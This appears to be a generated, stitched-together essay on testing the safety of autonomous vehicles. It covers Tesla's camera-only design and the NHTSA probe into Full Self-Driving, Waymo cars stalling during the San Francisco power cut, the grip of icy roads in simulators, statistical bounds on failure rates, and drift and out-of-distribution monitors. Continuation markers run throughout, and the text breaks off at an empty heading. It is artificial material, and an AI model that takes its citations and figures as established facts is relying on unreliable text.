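Whether to add a sensor or manage without one has become a public dispute. Tesla stopped using radar in 2021 and relies on cameras, while Waymo uses cameras, radar and lidar. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes his further claim that Tesla's vision software had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier.

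The second argument has merit, because when two sensors disagree, the software must choose which to use, and a poor radar could make a car brake for an obstacle that does not exist. According to 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report, Musk conceded in private messages that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available. The report adds that such radar is now common, which weakens this defence.

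The main argument for using several kinds of sensor is that they can fail for different reasons. Sun glare can blind a camera but has little effect on radar. Lidar uses light, which fog can scatter, so Jalopnik's claim that the same is true of lidar is too broad.

The comparison with people is incomplete because careful drivers slow down when they cannot see far. A car with only cameras could do the same. With 20 m of clear road instead of 50 m, the earlier formula gives a safe speed of 49 km/h at μ = 0.7. Such a car might therefore be safe in fog, though slower, provided it can detect how far its cameras can see.

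NHTSA, the US road safety agency, is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, notices poor visibility in time. FSD includes a system that should detect poor visibility and warn the driver to take over. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after reports of four crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). An engineering analysis is a required step before the agency can seek a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026).

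NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's FSD now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In some, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla later updated the warning system, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes, according to Jalopnik. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

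The latest public step appears to be NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July. Electrek (2026) reports that it has 24 parts and includes a request for an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests that someone at Tesla thought radar had prevented crashes, but it doesn't show how many, or whether cameras could have prevented them too. Tesla's reply is due by 12 August, according to 凤凰网. NHTSA has not yet established a defect that would require a recall.

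These crashes may combine two kinds of failure. If glare hid a vehicle completely, the camera had a sensing gap, and radar might have detected the vehicle. But an image washed out by glare is usually recognizable as faulty, so failing to notice the glare would be a recognition failure. Better software could correct that without radar, although the driver would still need time to respond. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 2 seconds to react travels 56 m before braking.

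Majumdar and colleagues introduce their work with the disagreement between Tesla and Waymo but do not settle it. Settling it would require a model of what each set of sensors records in fog, glare and dust, and of how often cars encounter these conditions. Nine crashes show that a camera-only car's warning system can fail when the driver needs it. They do not show whether FSD crashes more often than it would with radar, because the number of miles driven in poor visibility is missing.

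### When every car asks for help at once

When a power cut in San Francisco caused problems for Waymo's cars, they needed outside information, which a Waymo car can get by asking a person at a remote centre. More sensors would not have prevented the problems. As Jacobs points out in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, the cars already have lidar, radar and cameras.

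On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a response.

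Suppose, for example, that 800 cars each send staff one question an hour and stop until they get an answer. That is about 13 questions a minute, and the staff can answer 20, so waits are short. During a power cut, each moving car sends a question every 10 minutes instead. The queue grows to 600 cars, at which point the 200 still moving send 20 questions a minute, as many as the staff can answer. Each waiting car is stopped for half an hour. Doubling the staff would still leave 400 cars waiting, for 10 minutes each. If the cars had information about the power cut and went back to one question an hour, the original staff could keep up.

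*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably a count of stops, since Jacobs puts Waymo's whole Bay Area fleet at just over 800 and one car could stop several times. Ordinary traffic jams may also have caused some of the stops, so the total does not show how many cars were waiting for remote staff.

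Stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, SFCTA reports. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Hundreds of stopped cars can block a city, though one alone may do little harm. Stanford CIS, a Stanford University centre that studies technology and law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff handling each car separately might not have been able to clear the road.

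Waymo could have limited the damage by restricting service sooner. It told a newspaper at 4 p.m. that its cars were still operating, and it paused service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The mayor had texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire engine.

Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This addresses a context gap, because the electricity company had this information and the cars did not. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it first deployed its cars. The requests had worked in smaller power cuts, but those cuts did not test what would happen when much of the fleet needed help at once.

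A disaster could also cut the connection to remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut affected mobile networks as well as traffic lights. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, calls for federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, and Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

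Backup staff would not help a car that has no signal, so each car also needs a safe action it can take without a reply, such as clearing the junction before it stops. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote staff it has per car, which makes it hard for the city to judge how long the queue for help would be next time.

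## Testing conditions that the test data may also leave out

Waymo had not learned from small power cuts how its cars would behave in a large one. Tests of a driving system can likewise fail to show how it will behave in conditions they leave out. If the van's cameras cannot distinguish ice from water, a test set made only from their images cannot distinguish them either.

Suppose the team collects 1,000 images of roads that look wet, of which 50 are icy. People label all of them "wet" by eye. The van's software also classifies every image as "wet", so it scores 100% and misses every icy road. Adding more images labelled by eye would not reveal the problem.

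A simulator can leave out the same condition. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a driving system in which an AI model classifies the road as dry, wet or snowy from a camera image. The system converts this label into a grip value and limits its speed, braking and steering accordingly. In simulated runs on snow with no other vehicle ahead, it completed all 18, while a version that always assumed dry grip completed only 6. This is good evidence that adapting to grip helps when the road's appearance reveals it.

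But the test roads were also only dry, wet or snowy, so no run included ice that looks like water. If the software classified such ice as "wet", the controller might use μ = 0.4, the value for the wet test roads, and let the car go much too fast.

Many standard driving datasets and simulators do not fully account for how well tyres grip the road. *VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 driving datasets and finds that none controlled friction. *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists nine other driving simulators, none of which sets friction automatically from the weather. A developer using one of these simulators could add rain to the scene without making the road any harder to brake on.

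### Measuring the true condition

The team needs a measurement of grip that does not come from the van's sensors. If it tows a friction meter along the roads in the 1,000 images, it will find the 50 icy ones. The software's measured accuracy then falls to 95%, and its detection rate for ice is zero.

Each triggering condition needs a unit, boundary values and a way to measure its true value, according to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023). Car testers already have these for tyre grip. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2025), a test protocol from Europe's new-car safety programme, defines a peak braking coefficient based on the maximum deceleration of a rolling tyre and refers to a United Nations regulation for the measurement method.

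*Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) gives a simple example of an independent check. The researchers attached a force gauge to a racing vehicle and pulled until it slipped, 45 times in all. They measured friction coefficients of about 0.69 on ceramic tile, 0.84 on acrylic and 1.02 on cardboard, then compared these with the vehicle's own estimates. The pull measures static friction, which can differ from the peak grip of a rolling tyre, so a friction meter would be better for the van.

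The reference instrument should also err for different reasons than the system under test. The optical sensor that Hariharan and colleagues used was a reasonable check on software that reads wheel speeds, but it would be a weaker check on a camera, because thin ice might cause errors in both optical instruments.

Ice can melt within minutes of sunrise, and traffic can clear the wheel tracks while the rest of the lane stays icy. The team should therefore measure grip where the van's tyres run, just before or after the test.

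### Changing only the grip

A paired test runs the same scene twice and changes only the hidden condition. If a van instead crosses a wet bridge in light traffic and an icy one in heavy traffic, testers can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the ice. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes comparing each test with a run that lacks the triggering condition, which also helps find the level at which the condition starts to matter.

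*SceneFactory-3D* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a large paired test in simulation. Twelve vehicles shared a two-lane road whose right lane closed after 150 m, and five of them had to merge. The researchers kept the starting positions and controllers fixed and lowered the grip only on the closing lane. They measured the share of vehicles that got past the closure without hitting another vehicle, leaving the road or entering the closed section.

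They compared three kinds of learned policy, each trained four times with different random seeds, and two conventional planners. The learned policies drove in 1,024 versions of the scene for each road condition, and the conventional planners in 32.

| Controller | Vehicles that passed at μ = 1 | Drop at μ = 0.35 | Drop at μ = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned on normal roads | 81% | 27 points | 57 points |
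| Given further training on varied roads | 87% | 12 points | 49 points |
| Given the same training, plus the grip and slope ahead | 86% | 5 points | 26 points |
| IDM-17, which follows the vehicle ahead by a formula | 68% | 1 point | 18 points |
| PDM-Closed-17, which compares possible paths | 100% | 6 points | 19 points |

The 18% drop at μ = 0.18 reported in the paper's abstract is close to the result for the conventional planners but far below the average drop for the learned policies. Individual learned policies lost between 6 and 90 points. Results varied more with the random seed than with the kind of training, so a team that tested one trained policy of each kind could have ranked them in almost any order.

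Some of the loss comes from the simulator's rules. When a sliding vehicle overturned, the simulator restarted the whole scene and recorded a failure for every vehicle that had not yet passed. For the learned policies, the share of vehicles that passed in the open lane, where grip had not changed, fell from 82–88% to 28–62%, but collisions there rose only from about 1% to 3–6%.

The policies that received the true grip for points up to 40 m ahead still did not slow down before the slippery patch. They did slow down before a steep descent, so they could use advance information. This is a response failure, which a better grip sensor would not correct. A team can run the same check on the van by supplying the correct grip by hand before buying a sensor.

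The choice of measurement can also hide an effect. Zhu and colleagues tested two policies on 64 road layouts, one that received data on surface water and one that had trained only on dry roads. On a moderately wet road (μ = 0.86), both reached about 78% of their destinations. But the braking each vehicle would have needed at its worst moment to avoid a neighbour averaged 27.8 m/s² for the policy with water data and 58.7 m/s² for the other.

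At μ = 0.86, tyres can provide at most 8.4 m/s² of deceleration, so braking alone could not have achieved either average. A few very close encounters may dominate the averages, because the required braking rises steeply as the gap shrinks. The better policy was also trained on wet roads, so the comparison does not show how much the water data helped.

*Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) also changed two things at once. It simulated automatic emergency braking in 925 crash cases. The system avoided 36.4% of the crashes without grip data, and 62.3% when it had grip data and the researchers had also removed another condition for starting to brake. The difference is about 240 crashes, but the simulation does not show how many of these depended on grip, which separate tests of each change would have shown.

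When the system knew how much grip the road had, late detection of the other vehicle became a more common cause of the remaining crashes, because the system has to start braking earlier on a slippery road.

### Braking on a surface with known grip

A test track has enough empty space for engineers to see how a real vehicle behaves when it loses grip and slides. In *冰雪环境下车辆自动紧急制动系统测试与评价方法研究*, Xi, Shen and colleagues (2026) note a lack of methods for testing emergency braking on ice and snow, and propose six scenarios. They judge a vehicle by whether it hits the target and by its orientation after the system activates. The second measure is useful because a car that stops short of a lorry can still be unsafe if it spins into the next lane.

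For the van, engineers could prepare two lanes that look alike but differ in grip, such as wet asphalt and wet, smooth tiles of the same colour. They would measure both with a friction meter, then send the van down each at the same speed. If it approaches both in the same way, it has not detected the difference in time, which is acceptable only if its speed is low enough for the slippery lane.

Wet tiles reproduce the grip of ice but not its temperature. A system that uses a thermometer might correctly rule out ice on a summer afternoon and then slide on the tiles. The team therefore needs some tests on real ice, including thin, dark ice.

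### Checking the simulator against measurements

A track test covers a few surfaces at a few speeds, so most teams also rely on simulation. They first need to check that the simulated road behaves like a real one. One check uses only the stopping-distance formula, d = v²/(2μg).

*Investigating Value of Curriculum Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports braking distances from 80 km/h in a driving simulator. The last column below shows the distance the formula gives for the same grip.

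| Road | μ | Simulated distance | Distance from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 80.5 m | 31.5 m |
| Rainy | 0.4 | 84.1 m | 62.9 m |
| Snowy | 0.28 | 91.0 m | 89.9 m |

Snow should add 58 m to the dry distance but adds only 10.5 m in the simulator, even though the snowy result looks right on its own. Reaction time cannot explain the shortfall, because it would add the same distance on every road. The developers had adjusted the simulator to follow the proportions in an earlier study, in which distances also rose too little for the stated grip. A driving policy that ignored snow would face only a small penalty in this simulator, so a good score there would be weak evidence of safe winter driving.

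*SceneFactory-3D* passes a similar check. A simulated vehicle braking fully from 16 m/s (58 km/h) stopped within a 140 m slippery patch at μ = 0.12 but not at μ = 0.08. The formula gives stopping distances of 109 m and 163 m. However, Zhu and colleagues describe the simulator as verified but not calibrated, meaning they have checked that it follows its equations but have not fitted it to measurements of real vehicles.

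Water is harder to simulate because its effect depends on speed. The original *SceneFactory* calculates the grip of a wet road for 50 km/h and keeps that value for the whole run. For 2 mm of water on one type of asphalt, the value is about 0.001, so low that a car would need almost 10 km to stop from 50 km/h. A real car that hydroplanes can regain grip by slowing down. Because the simulated car cannot, a policy trained there would have little reason to learn to slow down. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge they have not checked the friction model against measured braking.

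Running a policy in a second simulator is an easy way to find out how much it depends on the first. Zhu and colleagues trained a policy with a simple model of vehicle motion that had no suspension or sideways slip. It reached every destination in that model, but only 47.3% in a more detailed one. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that its policies made no meaningful progress in another simulator, CARLA, until the researchers randomly varied how strongly each vehicle responded to steering and acceleration commands. They also randomly varied the friction coefficient without giving it to the policies, but only between 0.7 and 1.3, so training never included an icy road.

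Two simulators can leave out the same thing, so agreement between them does not replace measurements. A high score on ordinary asphalt does not replace them either. In *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026), all the policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs in the simulated dynamics they had trained with, even though one of those dynamics models missed details needed for safe manoeuvres. The researchers used turns on ice as a separate, harder test.

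Simulated sensor data need to be checked against real data. The CARLA driving simulator has no snow, so Yang and colleagues laid a snow texture over the road and used it for both training and testing. Their model classified 99.4% of test road surfaces correctly, but it may do worse on real snow, which can be dirty, patchy or half melted. The team could check this by photographing real roads, measuring their grip, and comparing the model's results on those photographs with its results in simulation.

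Some developers now generate test footage with video models, which predict how a scene will continue. Wang and colleagues tested 12 of these models against a detailed simulation of vehicle motion. One measure was the share of frames in which the car's acceleration stayed within the available grip. The best model scored 74% and the worst 39%. Video from the reference simulation itself scored only 90%, because recovering motion from video introduces some error. Visual quality was only weakly related to correct motion, and the model with the best motion overall ranked ninth for appearance. Realistic-looking footage of a car stopping on ice may therefore show a stop that is physically impossible.

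Errors in simulated sensors and simulated roads can combine. *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles* (Guo, 2025) treats a car as within its operational design domain if it can brake to a stop within the distance at which its camera detects an obstacle. If a car detects an obstacle at 50 m but needs 60 m to stop, a simulator that puts the detection distance at 60 m and the braking distance at 50 m will wrongly show the car as safe.

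### Changing how long ago the cue appeared

The information the van needs may no longer be visible when it has to act. An officer who gave a stop signal may now be behind a lorry, or the van may have passed an ice warning a kilometre ago. A test made of single images or short clips cannot cover these cases. The clips in *VehDyn* last 5 seconds, which suits their purpose of checking vehicle motion but is too short to include a signal given 20 seconds before the van has to act.

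A paired test can also help show how long the software retains an officer's order to stop. The team replays the same clear junction twice, and in only one of the runs does an officer signal the van to stop beforehand. It then repeats the pair with the officer hidden for 2, 10, 30 and 60 seconds. If the van waits after 10 seconds but drives off after 30, the software retains the order for roughly 10 to 30 seconds. The team should also include runs in which the officer waves the van on, since a van that never moves would otherwise pass every test.

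Even a visible cue takes time to reach the controller. The model in *VLM-CASE* receives an image every 2 seconds and takes about 1.2 seconds to classify it. If a patch of snow comes into view just after one image, the controller may not receive the new label for 3.2 seconds. At 90 km/h, the highest target speed in the tests, the car travels 80 m in that time. A test that starts with snow already in view would not measure this delay.

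### Covering the list

*Situation coverage* is the share of listed situations that the tests include. Each test scenario combines a triggering condition with an operating situation, as *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* describes. If the van's team lists five triggering conditions and four operating situations, such as a bend or a junction, there are 20 combinations, and testing 18 of them gives 90% coverage.

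*Combinatorial coverage* measures how many combinations of several factors the tests have included. Suppose the team chooses three levels each of grip, light, tyre wear and traffic. This gives 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests can include every pair of levels, such as ice with worn tyres and ice with darkness. They include only a third of the combinations of any three factors. If the van fails only on ice, in the dark and with worn tyres, the team may well miss the failure.

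Neither measure shows that the list is complete. *VehDyn* fully covers its six factors, with all 10,080 combinations of five vehicle types, four friction coefficients, three manoeuvres, four speeds, 14 scenes and three lighting conditions. But Wang and colleagues matched the road's appearance to its grip, so the dataset does not include a road that looks wet but has the grip of ice. The dataset would need separate factors for appearance and grip to cover that case.

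Automatic scenario generation does not solve this by itself. In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) reviewed existing techniques and concluded that the generated scenarios did not meet the requirements of ISO 21448, though tools have changed since then.

Unexplained errors can reveal a missing factor. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a statistical search that adds a new triggering condition when the known ones do not explain the results. For example, if the van misses more cones on one road than light, rain and distance can explain, engineers should look for another cause there. The search depends on somebody noticing the errors, and a van that crosses black ice without braking may leave no sign that it misjudged the grip.

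### A thousand encounters without a failure

Statistics can put a limit on the failure rate for a known condition. Suppose the van meets ice 1,000 times and never fails. If its true chance of failure per encounter is p, and the encounters are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If the true rate were any higher, a run of this length without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. For n encounters without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. At a rate of 0.003, a fleet that met ice 10,000 times in a winter would still have 30 failures. The van would need 300,000 icy encounters without a failure to lower the bound to one in 100,000. Schnitzer and colleagues say more generally that a cautious approach requires an impractically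 large number of test samples.

The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent and typical of those in service, that the software stays the same, and that somebody notices every failure. If the van made its 1,000 crossings on the same bridge over ten nights, with the same ice each night, the team may have only ten independent encounters, and the bound would then be 26%. If only 100 of the encounters involved black ice, the bound for black ice is about 3%, ten times the overall figure.

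The team must also know which roads were icy. If one crossing in 200 is icy, the van needs about 200,000 crossings to encounter ice 1,000 times, and only an independent measurement can confirm the count. After a software change, the team must start the count again unless it can show that the change does not affect driving on ice.

### Estimating how many conditions are still unseen

The rule of three does not apply to a type of condition that nobody has met. The team can use the Good–Turing estimate, which Good published in 1953, to estimate the chance that the next encounter is of a new type. If the van records 10,000 encounters and 40 types appear exactly once, that chance is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

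To see why, we can remove one of the 10,000 encounters at random and check whether its type appears among the rest. For 40 of the encounters it doesn't, because their type appeared only once. Drawing one of these is like meeting a type the van has not seen. At this rate, the van would meet a new type about once every 250 encounters.

Types that have appeared only once are also a concern, because one encounter is too few to test how the van handles them. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to conditions with too few examples to support reliable performance. If 30 other types appeared exactly twice, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter is of a type seen once would be 2 × 30/10,000, or 0.6%. Adding the chance of a type never seen would bring the total to about 1%.

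These estimates measure how often unfamiliar types appear, not how dangerous they are. They also depend on how finely the team divides the types. If the team splits "ice" by thickness, temperature and age, more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise. If the van records black ice as "wet road", it can encounter black ice many times without adding a type to the list. The log therefore needs independent measurements as much as the test set does.

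Rare types may be too numerous to find one by one. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of them may cost too much if their distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that many rare events together make up a substantial share of the total. Suppose there are 10,000 hazardous types, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any encounter, so that together they affect 1% of encounters. In 10,000 encounters, the van would meet about 100 of them. Fixing all 100 would reduce the share of affected encounters only from 1% to 0.99%.

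Both calculations assume that future encounters come from the same mix as past ones. If the team collected its 10,000 encounters in a warm city between April and September, the 0.4% estimate does not apply to a northern city in January, where the van may meet freezing fog, snowploughs and salted bridges in its first week. The team can still use the earlier results for conditions that both cities share, but it needs a separate count for the new city and should restrict the van's speed or routes while that count is small.

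## Monitoring for conditions the inputs do not show

The mix of road conditions can change even while the van keeps to its old routes, and this is harder to notice than a move to a new city. Suppose the probability of ice on a road that looks wet is 0.0005 in a mild month and rises to 0.005 in a cold one. With the costs used earlier, the van should now slow down on every such road, so the team would like an alarm when the probability rises.

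If ice and water give the same camera readings, an alarm based only on those readings cannot detect the rise in icy roads from the mild month to the cold one. The alarm goes off for some sets of readings and not others, so how often it goes off depends only on how often each set occurs. Out of 100,000 wet-looking roads, 50 are icy in the mild month and 500 in the cold one, but the images have the same distribution in both months, so the alarm goes off equally often. A more sensitive threshold would increase alarms equally in both months.

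P(x) is the distribution of the readings, and P(y|x) is the probability of a condition, such as ice, given a reading. Here only P(y|x) has changed. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states that, without a record of the true conditions or outcomes, a monitor can detect a change in P(y|x) only if P(x) changes too.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) demonstrates the limit with 1.37 million Lending Club loans from 2008 to 2018. A model trained on the 2008 loans scored the later ones, while four monitors checked the borrowers' data and the model's scores for changes. One version of the experiment added random noise to three inputs, including income. Another left the inputs alone and switched the recorded outcome of up to 25% of the loans, from repaid to defaulted or the reverse. A third made both changes.

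The table gives two of the monitors' results for 2013. Both use the population stability index (PSI), which is 0 when a distribution matches that of the reference year and increases as the difference between them grows.

| Change to the 2013 loans | PSI of the inputs | PSI of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.890 | 1.029 |
| Noise in three inputs | 1.944 | 1.211 |
| The same noise, and 20% of outcomes switched | 1.944 | 1.211 |
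| 25% of outcomes switched | 1.890 | 1.029 |

Switching outcomes did not change any of the four monitors' results in any year. The monitors never receive the outcomes, so this was certain in advance and only confirms that the software works as designed. Borrowers and lending standards changed so much after 2008 that all four monitors exceeded their thresholds on the unaltered loans every year from 2012. A monitor that is always above its threshold cannot signal a new change by crossing it, so a team also has to watch how large the readings are and how fast they grow.

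A monitor can even miss a change that is present in its data. Many monitors reduce each observation to one score and check only the scores. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) constructed a case in which the averages of two related quantities shift substantially but the monitor's scores keep the same distribution. A simpler example is a van that monitors only the difference between air and road temperature. If both fall by 10°C, the difference stays the same, but a wet road may freeze.

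Measuring the true condition on a sample of roads can reveal the hidden change. For example, the team could measure friction on 1,000 randomly chosen wet-looking roads and raise an alarm if at least three are icy. On average, 0.5 of those roads would be icy in the mild month and 5 in the cold one, so the chance of an alarm would be about 1.4% in the mild month and 88% in the cold one. The van's team can measure grip the same day, whereas lenders can wait 12 to 36 months to learn whether a borrower defaults.

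### Unfamiliar inputs

An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) detector is software designed to flag inputs unlike the training data, such as a camera image of a road covered in volcanic ash. It can sometimes catch the ash, but it cannot help with ice that looks like water, because the training images include wet roads.

Many detectors reuse the neural network that does the main task. Some measure how far the network's internal description of an image is from those of the training images, and others check how uncertain the network is about its answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither quantity measures unfamiliarity. They trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so it never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. When they used a distance-based detector with this network to look for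 dogs, it scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A network's uncertainty can be misleadingly low, as when it labels a dog a cat with high confidence, or misleadingly high, as when a familiar image is ambiguous. On the van, misleadingly high uncertainty could set off alarms on ordinary wet roads. Li, Lu and colleagues also found that the features most useful for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image worked poorly for others, so a team cannot choose features without knowing what the van will encounter.

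Researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection *learnable* if a method, given enough familiar examples, can get as close as desired to the lowest possible error for every kind of unfamiliar input under consideration. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that this is impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, and that it can be impossible even when they do not. They concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, though they proved that detection is learnable under some narrower conditions.

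Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that detection is learnable, even with no fixed limit on the number of training examples. But detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples cover the familiar region.

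Ash may be far enough from ordinary asphalt for this method to work, but the method cannot detect ice that looks exactly like water, because the distance between them is zero. The designer must also know τ, which is hard to establish for conditions the van has never encountered.

### Weather and map data

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares current conditions with the limits of that domain. It can detect a change that the camera misses if it uses another input that changes with the likelihood of ice. Suppose ice forms only where the road surface is below freezing, and 0.5% of wet-looking roads at that temperature are icy. In the mild month, one wet-looking road in ten is below freezing, so 0.05% of wet-looking roads are icy. In the cold month, all of them are below freezing, so 0.5% are icy. The images stay the same, but the temperature data change, so the van can slow down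 from the first cold night.

The larger set of inputs has the same limit. If the salting crews go on strike, more roads will freeze at the same temperature, and the van would need the salting records as well as the camera and weather data to detect the change.

*Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists other sources a vehicle can use, including detailed maps, weather services, beacons at road works and its own record of faults. These sources have different delays and fail in different ways, so the software has to align their data by time and give less weight to poor data.

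Subramanian and Büker review several ODD monitors. One uses rain intensity to calculate how far lidar can detect objects, and from that a safe speed. Its rain figures came from earlier experiments, not live measurements, and its developers mention slippery roads but do not address them. Another design shrinks the ODD when a sensor deteriorates. For example, a van whose front camera fails could no longer use roads where it needs that camera to read traffic lights.

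*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, notes that a system's ODD does not always match the range of data its learned components can handle. The van might be within its ODD at 2°C in light rain even though none of its training images showed road spray on the lens. An ODD monitor would miss the spray, but an OOD detector might flag it.

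### Comparing redundant sensors

Another approach is to compare two sensors that cover the same area. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes such a monitor, built for a model car. It is part of a *dependability cage*, a design that adds monitors to an AI component and specifies how the system reacts to their alarms.

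The monitor uses the car's speed and steering to calculate a safety zone, mainly in the direction of travel. It receives one list of objects from the camera software and another from the lidar software, and removes objects that are outside the zone or out of date. It then compares the type, distance and size of the remaining objects. If the differences are within set thresholds, it reports that the lists are consistent.

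Aslam and colleagues tried the monitor in three scenes. It reported an inconsistency when lidar detected a wooden dummy inside the zone and the camera did not. It reported consistency when the dummy was outside the zone, and when both sensors detected a traffic light inside it. All three results were as intended, but nothing moved in any of the scenes, and they left the car's reaction to an inconsistency for future work.

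Two empty lists also count as consistent. This makes sense on a clear road, but the monitor would give the same result if both sensors missed a pedestrian. It would also report consistency on black ice, because neither list has an entry for grip.

The two lists were not fully independent, because both came from the same type of neural network and used distances from lidar. A wrong distance could therefore appear in both without causing a disagreement. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that a shared fault in sensing, software or timing can defeat both a safety check and the fallback behind it. For example, the same faulty distance might cause the van to fail to detect a barrier and then try to pull over into it.

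### Comparing commanded with actual motion

A vehicle's motion can reveal low grip without any measurement of the road surface. Suppose a van commands a deceleration of 3 m/s² on a level road where μ = 0.2. The tyres can provide at most μg, or 1.96 m/s², so the van falls at least 1.04 m/s² short. If the brakes are working, the shortfall shows that μ is below 3/9.81, or about 0.31, and the achieved deceleration divided by g gives a rough estimate of μ.

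The evidence of ice appears only after the van starts braking. At 50 km/h, the van travels 4.2 m during a detection delay of 0.3 s. The planned stopping distance was 32 m, but the van needs at least 49 m. If it is already braking as hard as the ice allows, the alarm cannot shorten that distance. The alarm can still warn the vans behind or help set a lower speed for this van at the next bridge.

When a van commands and achieves 1 m/s², its software can conclude only that the friction coefficient is at least 0.10. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* shows in simulation why software should ignore such moments when estimating friction. A standard estimator that updated its estimate throughout the drive had an average error of 0.288. The error fell to 0.103 when the estimator relied on tyre data only while slip clearly exceeded the measurement noise.

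*Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* tested a slip detector on a one-tenth-scale car. The software compared the commanded speed and rate of turn with the measured ones and reported a slip when either difference exceeded a threshold. In 56 runs, it detected all 148 slips and gave two false alarms, both after the car had lightly touched a wall.

On average, the software reported a slip 0.41 s after it became visible on video on tile, and 0.58 s after on acrylic, with the other surfaces in between. A car at 50 km/h travels about 6 to 8 m in that time. The results are impressive for such a simple check, but the slipperiest surface tested had a friction coefficient of about 0.69, far above that of ice.

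A downhill slope or weak brakes can also cause a shortfall. If the monitor uses the change in the van's speed, a 10% downhill slope reduces the deceleration by 0.98 m/s², almost as much as the ice in the example, so the monitor needs the slope from a map or a tilt sensor. Wheel speeds can help distinguish weak brakes from ice, because ice would make the wheels turn much more slowly than the van is moving and weak brakes would not.

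*Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (2026) recommends keeping different motion checks separate, because each supports a different conclusion. The van cannot brake at 15 m/s² on any road, so a plan that requires it is wrong. A speed reading that jumps by 20 km/h in a tenth of a second probably means a sensor fault. Disagreement with a learned model of the van's motion could mean that the road is unusual or that the model is poor. If the software records all of these as "motion alarm", engineers will not know whether to investigate the plan, the sensor, the road or the model.

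### Commands that stay in force

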